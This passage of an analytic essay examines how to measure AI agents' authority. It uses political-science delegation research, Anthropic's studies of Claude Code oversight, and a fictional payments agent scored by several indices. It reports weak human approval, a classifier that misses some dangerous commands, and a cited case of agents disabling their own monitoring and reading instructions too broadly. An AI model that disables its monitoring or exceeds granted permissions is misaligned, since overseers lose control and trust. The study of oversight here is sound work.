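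In the model, subordinates also work harder when they are less likely to be overruled, which gives principals a reason to accept some loss of control. This probably doesn't apply to the invoice agent, which has no obvious reason to prepare payments less carefully when a clerk might reject them.

### An overseer who never intervenes

Counting how often a principal steps in is an unreliable way to measure an agent's real authority, because a principal that never intervenes may be either powerless or perfectly obeyed. Until the late 1970s, most political scientists studying Congress thought it had little control over agencies, partly because it rarely cut their budgets, revised their mandates or rejected nominees. But in 1982 Weingast and Moran argued in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that Congress would also rarely step in if its control were very effective, because agencies that expect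 punishment for defying Congress will avoid defying it. Epstein and O'Halloran call this "the problem of observational equivalence".

An overseer may also rely on other people to monitor the agent. Epstein and O'Halloran cite McCubbins and Schwartz's distinction between "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems themselves, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for interest groups to complain. If agencies fear complaints enough to avoid provoking them, interest groups never have to complain.

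Weingast and Moran sought a better test in the Federal Trade Commission, which many people in the late 1970s considered a runaway agency. They asked whether the commission chose different cases when the preferences of its Senate oversight subcommittee changed. They measured those preferences using ratings of senators by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. The ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on issues involving the commission.

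In years between 1964 and 1976 when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on fur, wool and textile labels. The subcommittee's membership changed almost completely after the 1976 election, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. That year, the Senate held hostile hearings, and Congress began to halt some of the commission's best-known investigations. Weingast and Moran conclude that the new members were reversing their predecessors' policies, which the commission had been following.

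This is better evidence than the number of hearings, because a powerless overseer's preferences shouldn't affect the agency's work. But it covers only one agency, and the growth of the consumer movement could have influenced the senators and the commission separately.

Statutory indices can't resolve the ambiguity either. According to Weingast and Moran, 193 statutes already contained a legislative veto, one of the fourteen constraints on Epstein and O'Halloran's list. A coder marks the veto as present whether Congress uses it often, gets its way by threatening to use it, or has forgotten it.

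### What Anthropic measured

AI agents leave much more detailed records than agencies do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two sets of these records from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The other comes from its public API, the interface that other companies use to build agents on its models. The API data covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, into sessions.

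For Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of each turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

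The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation. It also suggests that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time the agent runs, and an agent might finish five hours of human work in twenty minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable.

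Turn length is also a weak measure of authority. An agent can spend half an hour waiting for tests to finish without deciding anything, and a faster model can make the same decisions in a shorter turn.

Claude scored 998,481 randomly chosen API tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. A higher autonomy score means that the agent appears to be operating more independently and relying less on explicit instructions. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

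| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Trading cryptocurrency and sending reminders get almost the same autonomy score, although a bad trade usually does more harm than a bad reminder. Their risk scores differ slightly and may understate the difference, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

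Claude had no fixed criteria for each score and relied on its general judgment. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare actions and gives little weight to any single score. Averaging the scores also treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal.

The study estimates that 73 percent of tool calls involved a human in some way and that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Humans were involved in 67 percent of calls for complex work, compared with 87 percent for the simplest tasks. These are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and all came from one company's models.

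### From approving to interrupting

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions used full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns for people with around ten sessions to around 9 percent for more experienced users.

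A level based on approval would record only the first of these changes. On the OECD's four-step scale, for example, turning on auto-approval moves an agent from acting if a human approves to acting unless a human stops it. The higher level is correct, because the user has given up the right to refuse each action in advance. But experienced users also stepped in more often while the agent worked, so they had not stopped overseeing it. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, these users had moved part of the way from police patrols toward fire alarms.

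This is probably right, but the figures don't show how much oversight remained. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so some of the new interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. And the auto-approval figures count sessions while the interruption figures count turns, so the users who stopped approving actions may not be the ones who interrupted most.

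Part of the rise may also reflect who kept using the agent rather than users changing their habits. The approval and interruption data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

Many interruptions don't correct anything. Across all users, 32 percent of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrections, which was the most common reason, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If the 32 percent also holds for experienced users, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in about 3 percent of turns.

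The agent's own questions also limit its authority. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 35 percent were to let the user choose between approaches. Approval settings don't show how often the agent stops to ask, and users can't rely on being asked, because the agent may fail to ask when it should.

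### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring real authority. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, attributed each one to Claude or the user, and separated planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

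This is much more informative than a single level because it shows which kinds of decisions the user has kept. But a model chose which decisions counted as meaningful, and each counts equally, as provisions do in the delegation ratio. Some decisions are also shared. If Claude offers two approaches and the user picks one, Claude has still ruled out every other approach, as the computer does at level 3 on Sheridan's scale.

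Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A long chain of actions doesn't necessarily mean the agent had more authority. Experts' prompts set off about 12 actions and novices' only about five, but an expert who specifies exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce may get more work from the agent while leaving it fewer choices. Still, chains were longest, at about 16 actions, when Claude also made most of the planning decisions, so the number of actions has some relation to authority.

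### How often people say yes

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. This figure is ambiguous in the same way as Congress's silence. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so users might approve about 97 percent even if they read every one carefully.

To test whether people paid attention to permission requests or approved them out of habit, the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that an attentive person would refuse. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after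 50 or more requests. We would expect this decline from Aghion and Tirole's account of overload. The results suggest that the right to refuse gave most testers very little real authority over individual commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting a company's code. But they knew the vendor was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was introducing a product that replaces most approvals. Even so, the testers caught only 5 percent of dangerous commands, so real users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

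People paid more attention to plans than to individual permissions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3 percent of permission requests. Rejecting a plan may be a normal way to revise it, so the two rates aren't equivalent. Still, the gap fits the June finding that people keep most of the planning and leave the execution to the agent. Counting both kinds of approval as "human approval required" would hide this difference.

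Anthropic used these results to justify changing the default. From August 14, new sessions on individual and team plans ran in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the classifier would still have let the other 11 percent through.

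The new default also makes later usage figures hard to compare with the February ones. A rise in sessions without manual approval might now mean only that people kept the default. An autonomy level based on manual approval would also rise, even though an automated check had replaced the human one and, at least in Anthropic's test, caught far more.

### What a score of granted authority can claim

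A score of granted authority can describe who has the right to decide and who can refuse. A company needs to know this before it turns an agent on, when there is no record of use to examine, and again after a mistake, when someone has to answer for it. The clerk who approved 400 payments without reading them could have refused any of them, and the company can reasonably ask why the clerk never did.

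The score can't show whose choices usually take effect or whether a human check works, so evidence about both has to come from the system in use. A company could copy the experiment with the testers by adding a few false invoices to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk catches. It could also follow Weingast and Moran's approach by changing its payment policy and seeing whether the agent's proposals change too.

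The score also doesn't always give an upper limit on what the delegate can do. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic considers a rule that allows any Python program practically equivalent to allowing every command, because Python can do almost anything the user's computer can. OpenAI also found agents interpreting routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had meant to give, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A limit that software enforces, such as a container, is therefore a better guide to the most an agent can do than a limit the agent has to interpret.

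Records of use can't replace the score, because they miss powers that agents have but haven't used. In Anthropic's API data, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents could have taken such an action. An agent that has had permission for a year to delete a customer database, but has never done so, would look harmless in a log of its tool calls.

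## One AI agent scored by each method

Suppose a small company has an AI agent that handles its payments. Because the company and agent are fictional, we can change one thing at a time and see which scores change. A fictional case can show that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does. Real agents with such powers are becoming more common. Stein found that the number of published packages of agent tools that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

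The company writes the agent a mandate that lists 20 kinds of action. For each kind, the mandate either leaves something for the agent to decide or gives a fixed instruction. For example, the agent pays salaries on the 25th of each month in the amounts listed on the payroll, so it has nothing to decide. The company is considering three setups.

| Kinds of action | Setup A | Setup B | Setup C |
|---|---|---|---|
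| Pay invoices over $10,000, pay smaller invoices, issue refunds, choose suppliers | Agent decides | Fixed | Agent decides |
| Accept early-payment discounts, dispute invoices | Agent decides | Fixed | Agent decides |
| Set payment dates, choose which account pays | Agent decides | Agent decides | Agent decides |
| Name files, sort expenses, word payment reminders, choose which invoice to process next | Agent decides | Agent decides | Agent decides |
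| Convert currencies, charge late fees, record payments, store invoices, send receipts, back up records | Fixed | Fixed | Agent decides |
| Pay salaries, pay taxes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Actions left to the agent | 12 | 6 | 18 |

The company can also attach constraints, and an illustrative list for a payments agent has ten types: prior approval, later veto, expiry date, spending cap, reporting, consultation, appeal, exempted cases, required procedure and outside audit. This list combines the two kinds of approval in Epstein and O'Halloran's list of fourteen and omits public hearings, compensations and limits on appointments.

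Setup B has no constraints. Setups A and C have the same five, each of which applies to a single action:

- Prior approval: a manager must approve any payment over $10,000.
- Spending cap: a refund can't exceed $200.
- Reporting: the agent must tell the manager whenever it disputes an invoice.
- Expiry date: the power to accept early-payment discounts ends on June 30.
- Required procedure: the agent must get three quotes before it chooses a supplier.

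### Equal scores for different agents

If each kind of action counts as one provision, Epstein and O'Halloran's formula gives these discretion scores:

A: 12/20 × (1 − 5/10) = 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

B: 6/20 × (1 − 0/10) = 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

C: 18/20 × (1 − 5/10) = 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

On Feng and colleagues' scale, A and C are at level 4 (approver), because the manager signs off only on large payments. B is at level 5 (observer), because nobody approves anything it does.

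A and B have the same index, but B has a higher level, while A and C have the same level but different indices. That is a reason to report both scores. But neither method puts A above B, even though most people would say that A has much more authority. The agent in setup A chooses suppliers and decides which invoices to pay. In setup B it pays every invoice that matches an order, in full, and chooses only the date, the account and some clerical details.

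B's higher level depends on a single approval. If the company stopped requiring approval for large payments in setup A, that agent would also move to level 5, and its index would rise to 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. Dropping the duty to report disputes would raise the index by the same amount but leave the level at 4. It seems wrong for the index to treat those two changes equally, and the level does better here. But Feng and colleagues warn against reading too much into the step from 4 to 5. They conclude that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that can do so after a simple approval.

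### Approval for one action or for all twelve

After a bad month, the manager decides to require approval for all 12 of the actions left to the agent in setup A, from large payments to file names.

| | Approval for large payments only | Approval for all 12 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion index | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Constraint frequency ratio | 5/20 = 0.25 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Index using the frequency ratio | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
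| Level on Feng and colleagues' scale | 4 | 1 |

The index doesn't change, because prior approval already counted as present when it applied to one action. A company that looked only at the index would conclude that the manager's extra work had no effect.

The frequency ratio rises because the mandate now has 16 uses of a constraint (12 approvals and the four other constraints) instead of 5. If this ratio replaces the share of types in the formula, the score falls by almost three quarters, which is much closer to what happened.

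But this version can produce negative scores. Franchino and colleagues treat the number of major provisions in a law as the upper limit on its constraints, but a company can easily attach several constraints to one action. If all five types of constraint applied to all 12 actions, constraints would appear 60 times in the mandate, the frequency ratio would be 3, and the index would be 0.60 × (1 − 3), or −1.2. Epstein and O'Halloran's formula avoids negative scores only if the constraint ratio stays between 0 and 1.

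The drop to level 1 is also uncertain. The payments agent fits level 1 in that it waits for approval of every action it proposes. But at level 1 the user also does the planning, and the payments agent still works out for itself what to do. A rater who gave more weight to planning could leave the agent at level 4, since users at that level may choose which actions need their approval.

Cihon and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they rated agents' code. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools for finding information. They suggest the answer might depend on what kinds of action need approval.

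### Sheridan's levels, action by action

Each of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describes a single decision, so the scale suits that kind of detail. The ratings for setup A, which requires approval only for large payments, are as follows.

| Action | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices over $10,000 | 5 | The agent acts if the manager approves |
| Dispute invoices | 7 | The agent acts and always reports |
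| The other ten actions left to the agent | 8 | The agent acts, and reports if the manager asks |
| The eight fixed instructions | None | The company decided in advance |

The fixed instructions have no place on the scale, just as an autopilot holding a pilot's heading has none.

When approval covers all 12 actions, every rating becomes level 5. The list therefore shows exactly what the manager changed.

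Reducing this list to one number for the whole agent requires choosing how to combine its entries. Suppose that in a typical month the agent pays three large invoices, disputes ten and takes 4,000 other actions that the mandate leaves to it. The large invoices come to $90,000 of the $150,000 it pays out.

- By number of actions, the agent is at level 8, because more than 99 percent of what it does is at that level.
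- By money, it is at level 5, because 60 percent of the money needs approval.
- By its strictest control, it is also at level 5.
- By its loosest control, it is at level 8.

Averaging the 12 ratings gives 7.7, but doing so treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. The other answers are all valid. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone checks most of the money would want the 5, while a manager who wants to know how much the agent does unwatched would want the 8. Reporting "level 5" or "level 8" without the rule that produced it could mislead either of them.

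The ratings also depend on how the mandate divides the work. This mandate separates payments above and below $10,000. If it had a single entry for paying invoices, that entry would be at level 5 for some payments and level 8 for others. Refunds already have this problem, since the agent can issue them freely up to $200 but not at all above that.

A mandate doesn't always determine the level, either. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a user approve constraints in advance and leave the agent to buy alone. But it also lets a merchant that is unsure it can meet the request bring the user back to confirm the purchase. The merchant can therefore drop a purchase to level 5 after the user has delegated it.

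### The denominator

The company's lawyer now rewrites the mandate for setup A, with approval for large payments only, and splits each of the eight fixed instructions in two. "Pay the amounts on the payroll on the 25th" becomes one instruction about amounts and another about dates. The mandate now has 28 entries instead of 20, and the index falls:

12/28 × (1 − 5/10) = 0.43 × 0.50 = 0.21

The agent's authority has not changed. If the lawyer had instead merged all eight instructions into one that told the agent to follow the accounts manual, the index would have risen to 12/13 × 0.50, or 0.46. The same agent can thus score anywhere from 0.21 to 0.46, a range larger than the difference between setups A and C.

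Epstein and O'Halloran had some protection against this, because the same publication summarized all the laws they studied. No single publication summarizes the mandates that companies write for agents, so a vendor that wanted its agent to look tightly controlled could pad the mandate with instructions that make no difference.

One partial fix would be to drop the denominator and multiply the number of actions left to the agent by the share of constraint types not in use. Setup A then scores 12 × 0.50, or 6, however many fixed instructions there are. Setup B also scores 6, and setup C scores 9. But splitting the agent's powers still changes the score. If the mandate listed naming invoices, naming receipts and naming reports as three separate powers, setup A would score 7.

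The same difficulty is more extreme with short mandates. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. AP2 recommends that such a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. If a coder counts this as one action with a spending cap and an expiry date, the index is 1 × (1 − 2/10), or 0.80. An agent that may buy two tickets once would score far above one that runs a company's accounts. The request to be close to the main stage probably narrows the agent's choice more than the expiry date does, but it matches none of the ten types of constraint.

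The number of constraint types is also a denominator, so adding types can raise the index. AP2 lets developers add types as long as they define each one's name, structure and checking rule. If developers added five types and the company used none of them, a coder who updated the list would have to raise setup A's index from 0.30 to 0.60 × (1 − 5/15), or 0.40.

### Permission to run any code

The company gives the agent in setup A one more power, which is to write and run any code it likes. On paper this is a single new action:

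13/21 × (1 − 5/10) = 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

The index rises by 0.01. It would rise more if the company kept the same number of entries and let the agent choose when to back up its records. But the new power may include all the others. With access to the company's systems, a program could pay suppliers, rename files, rewrite the ledger, or do things nobody thought to put in the mandate, so the list of 20 actions no longer describes what the agent can do.

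A coder could respond to this in at least three ways.

| How the coder treats the new power | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| As one more action | 13/21 × 0.50 | 0.31 |
| As leaving every action to the agent | 1 × 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As leaving every action to the agent, and counting only constraints that code can't get around | 1 × 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row assumes that the company's bank enforces two of the five constraints, the approval for large payments and the cap on refunds. The other three are only instructions to the agent. The score of 0.80 therefore measures what the agent is able to do rather than what it is allowed to do. For example, the agent is still required to get three quotes, even if it can skip that step. But 0.80 is the more useful figure for someone worried that an agent will misread its instructions.

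Payment protocols can also enforce constraints from outside the agent. AP2 requires merchants and payment providers to check a mandate's constraints with conventional, predictable software rather than a language model. Even an agent that can run any code shouldn't be able to get a payment approved outside those constraints, but the check covers only payments made through the protocol.

Counting an AI agent's tools can greatly understate what it can do. Cloudflare, which provides security and network services for websites, lets agents use its entire API. According to its documentation, the API has more than 2,500 endpoints (roughly, separate operations). Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes how an agent can reach them all through two tools. One searches for operations, and the other executes code that the model has written to call them. The documentation now lists a third tool, for searching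 the instructions.

Suppose a mandate combined this access with eight fixed instructions. If every endpoint counted as a power, the delegation ratio would be 2,500/2,508, or more than 0.99. If only the tool that executes code counted, the same powers would give a ratio of 1/9, or 0.11.

Developers have a good reason to prefer the short list, which uses far fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. According to Cloudflare's figures, reported by InfoQ (2026), giving a model access to the API through the two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 1.17 million if the model had to read a description of every endpoint. A measure of authority based on counting tools will therefore probably give lower scores as agents become more powerful.

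Cloudflare publishes a list of endpoints, so a coder could count those instead. No such list exists for arbitrary code on a company's own computer. Stein acknowledges the same limit in studying published tools, since a tool list shows how common general-purpose tools are but not what agents do with them. General-purpose tools' share of downloads rose from 41 percent to 50 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools are also hard to identify. Human experts agreed with the model that sorted the tools 72 percent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3.

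For an agent like this, listing what its code can reach probably makes more sense than listing what it can do. The company could record which bank accounts, passwords and network addresses the code can access. That list is finite, and it would distinguish an agent that runs code on an isolated machine from one that runs code with the company's bank login. Cihon and colleagues' ratings partly do this. Permission to run any code moves the payments agent from the middle to the higher rating for actions, and their separate rating for environment depends on what the code can reach.

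### Unequal stakes

In setup A, the power to name files adds as much to the index as the power to pay suppliers. A sensible fix is to weight each action by how much harm a bad decision could do.

Stein's estimates of stakes could supply weights, but they score occupations rather than individual actions. Naming a file and paying a supplier could both fall under bookkeeping and get the same weight. The estimates, which run from 0 to 100, come from a survey of workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's finances and reputation. Stein also found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorize prescriptions.

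So the weights here are invented too:

- 10 for the six actions that pay out money or commit the company to a supplier
- 3 for the six that affect costs or relations with suppliers and customers, which are discounts, disputes, payment dates, the choice of account, currencies and late fees
- 1 for the eight clerical actions

The weights add up to 86. The delegation ratio becomes the total weight of the actions left to the agent, divided by the total weight of all the actions:

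A: 56/86 × 0.50 = 0.33

B: 10/86 × 1 = 0.12

C: 66/86 × 0.50 = 0.38

Setup A now scores almost three times as high as setup B, which fits the intuition that choosing suppliers matters more than choosing file names. Setup C's lead over A shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06 because the six extra powers in C are mostly clerical.

Other weights give the same order but very different distances.

| Weights | A | B | C | A divided by B |
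|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (the original index) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 10, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| 100, 10, 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 9.3 |

With any of the unequal weights, C scores higher than A and A scores higher than B, so the ranking seems fairly safe. The claim that A has "nearly three times" the authority of B isn't safe. People would also disagree about individual weights. For example, a supplier waiting for money might give payment dates a 10, which would raise B's score from 0.12 to 0.18.

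Weights matter even more if setup B changes. Suppose the company replaces B's four clerical powers with the power to pay large invoices, pay small ones, issue refunds and choose suppliers, still with no constraints. The agent could now empty the company's bank account, but it still decides six of the 20 kinds of action, so the unweighted index stays at 0.30 and the agent stays at level 5. Only the weighted index changes, rising from 0.12 to 46/86, or 0.53.

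Weighting also keeps the denominator stable, provided that coders divide an action's weight whenever they split the action. If they split "pay taxes" into two instructions with a weight of 5 each, the total is still 86 and the score doesn't change.

Weighting the actions does not help with the constraints. Requiring approval for all 12 actions leaves setup A's weighted index at 0.33, just as it left the unweighted index at 0.30. There is also no obvious weight for permission to run any code. If it counted as much as the other 20 actions combined, setup A would score 142/172 × 0.50, or 0.41, but a weight half or twice as large would be just as easy to defend.

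### What each method registered

The next table shows how five changes to the agent affect its score under six methods. Four of the changes alter the agent's authority. The fifth, splitting the fixed instructions, doesn't, so a good measure should give the same score before and after it.

| Method | Six more powers, mostly clerical (A to C) | Approval for all 12 actions in A | Fixed instructions split in A | Running any code added to A | B's clerical powers swapped for payment powers |
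|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan's levels, action by action | Six more actions at level 8 | 11 actions drop to level 5 | No change | Understated: one more action at level 8 | Same levels, different actions |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Missed: stays at 4 | 4 to 1, though a rater could keep it at 4 | No change | Missed: stays at 4 | Missed: stays at 5 |
| Cihon and colleagues' ratings | Missed | Human in the loop: middle to lower | No change | Actions: middle to higher | Missed |
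| Discretion index | 0.30 to 0.45 | Missed: stays at 0.30 | False change: 0.30 to 0.21 | Understated: 0.30 to 0.31 | Missed: stays at 0.30 |
| Index using the frequency ratio | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.45 to 0.12 | False change: 0.45 to 0.35 | Understated: 0.45 to 0.47 | Missed: stays at 0.30 |
| Index weighted by stakes | 0.33 to 0.38 | Missed: stays at 0.33 | No change if coders split the weights | Depends on the weight chosen | 0.12 to 0.53 |

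## Comparing, averaging and setting thresholds

A company with many AI agents will want to rank them, average their scores, or set a limit that none may exceed. Autonomy levels and discretion indices allow different calculations, but with both, the result can depend on numbers that someone chose without much thought.

### Averaging levels

The labels 1 to 5 on a five-level scale only record an order, and any other rising series would record it just as well. If a sales department has two agents, at levels 1 and 5, and an accounts department has two at level 3, both departments average 3, but another series could give them different averages.

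| Labels for the five levels | Sales mean | Accounts mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 8 |

No agent has moved, but the labels alone can put either department ahead. If L1, L3 and L5 are the labels of levels 1, 3 and 5, then:

accounts mean − sales mean = ½ × [(L3 − L1) − (L5 − L3)]

So accounts has the higher mean whenever levels 1 and 3 are further apart than levels 3 and 5. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an operator at level 1, a consultant at level 3 and an observer at level 5. People could reasonably disagree about which of these two changes in role gives the agent more authority. Numbering the levels 1 to 5 treats the changes as equal without anyone having considered whether they are.

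Counts don't have this problem. Half of the sales agents are at level 4 or above and none of the accounts agents are, whatever the labels. If one department's share of agents at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, its mean can't be lower under any set of labels. Neither department meets this condition here, because sales has the larger share at or above levels 4 and 5, and accounts has the larger share at or above levels 2 and 3.

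Medians are also safe to compare when each is the level of an actual agent. If sales had agents at levels 1, 4 and 5 and accounts had three at level 3, the medians would be 4 and 3, and sales would stay ahead under any labels that kept the levels in order. With only two agents, at levels 1 and 5, the median is halfway between them, so it depends on the distances between levels.

### Stevens's rule and its critics

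Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the rule against averaging ordinal scores. He distinguished four types of scale (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio) and argued that a statistic suits a scale only if it remains valid after every change of numbers that the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, so medians and percentiles pass this test but means fail it. Means require at least an interval scale.

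However, Stevens admitted that psychologists' "illegal" averages often led to useful results, and he thought banning them would probably serve no good purpose. He wrote that the averages are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal.

Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, attacked the rule with a story. A retired professor sells two-digit shirt numbers from a machine, and the freshman team complains that its numbers are too low. Shirt numbers are only names, so the rule forbids averaging them. A statistician averages them anyway. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the 1,600 that the freshmen bought have a mean of 50.3:

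(54.3 − 50.3) / 16 × √1600 = 10

A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, however the numbers in the machine were distributed, so the freshmen have a good case that someone tampered with the machine. When the professor protests, the statistician answers that where the numbers came from doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) give the best reply to Lord in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. They point out that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The shirt numbers are nominal as names for players, but the statistician uses them to measure the machine's bias, which Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue has an interval scale. On their reading, the story is consistent with Stevens's rule.

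An auditor could apply Lord's method to autonomy levels. If two offices rated the same random mix of agents and one gave much lower levels on average, that would be good evidence that the offices rate differently. But the difference in means wouldn't measure how much authority separates an agent at level 2 from one at level 4.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object more broadly that the type of scale depends on the question as well as the numbers. They describe a raffle at a reception where guests received numbered tickets as they arrived. One guest correctly used the winning number, 126, as a name when she checked it against her own ticket, and then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room.

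Levels can gain extra meaning in the same way. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, suggests that a company might review a level 1 agent once a year and a level 4 agent every week. A manager planning the reviewers' workload could then replace those two levels with 1 and 52 and validly average them, though the result would measure how often agents are reviewed rather than how much authority they have.

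Velleman and Wilkinson also argue that the rule throws away information when steps are nearly equal, so it matters how unequal they are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, studied this for surveys that ask people to rate things like their satisfaction with life. They reran the analyses in 73 economics papers, with more than 28,000 estimates, and looked for order-preserving relabellings that would reverse the sign of an effect. They found one for about 60 percent of the results. The share fell to about 25 percent when they allowed only relabellings that seemed plausible from experiments on how people use such scales.

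To judge plausibility, they measured how uneven the gaps between labels are:

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps / largest standard deviation possible

A scale with equal gaps between levels scores 0, and one where a single gap covers the whole range scores 1. Values up to about 0.15 or 0.20 are treated as plausible. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and the labels 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 both score 0.56, so they would be far-fetched for a satisfaction survey. But a much smaller change can separate the sales and accounts departments. They tie when the gaps are equal, so labelling the top level 5.1 instead of 5 puts sales ahead.

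The survey evidence doesn't easily apply to autonomy levels. Many people who rate their lives from 0 to 10 seem to treat the steps as roughly equal, but autonomy levels are defined by written descriptions that weren't designed to be evenly spaced. Until someone measures the distances between levels, we can't say which labels are plausible.

Comparisons of size are more sensitive than comparisons of direction to how the steps on a scale are spaced. In one of Kaiser and Lepinteur's examples, it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the unhappiness of being unemployed if the steps are equal, but anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 if they are mildly uneven. A claim that autonomy rose "twice as much" in sales as in accounts would have the same weakness.

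Ordered-probit models partly solve this problem. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, by Liddell and Kruschke, recommends them. They treat each level as a band on a hidden continuous scale and estimate where the bands begin and end. But they assume that values on the hidden scale follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and Kaiser and Lepinteur note that relabelling causes very similar problems for them.

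### Weights in an index

A discretion index avoids labels but needs weights. Suppose a refunds agent decides 60 percent of the actions in its mandate and has half of the types of constraint on the coder's list, while a purchasing agent decides 40 percent and has a fifth of the types. Epstein and O'Halloran's formula puts the purchasing agent slightly ahead:

refunds agent: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30

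purchasing agent: 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32

If constraints count for half as much, the order reverses:

refunds agent: 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45

purchasing agent: 0.4 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.36

A cut much smaller than half is enough to reverse the ranking. The two agents tie when constraints have about 91 percent of their original weight, and below that the refunds agent leads. Lengthening the list of constraints has the same effect. If the coder adds one type that neither agent has to a list of ten, both agents score 0.33. If the coder adds a second unused type, the refunds agent leads.

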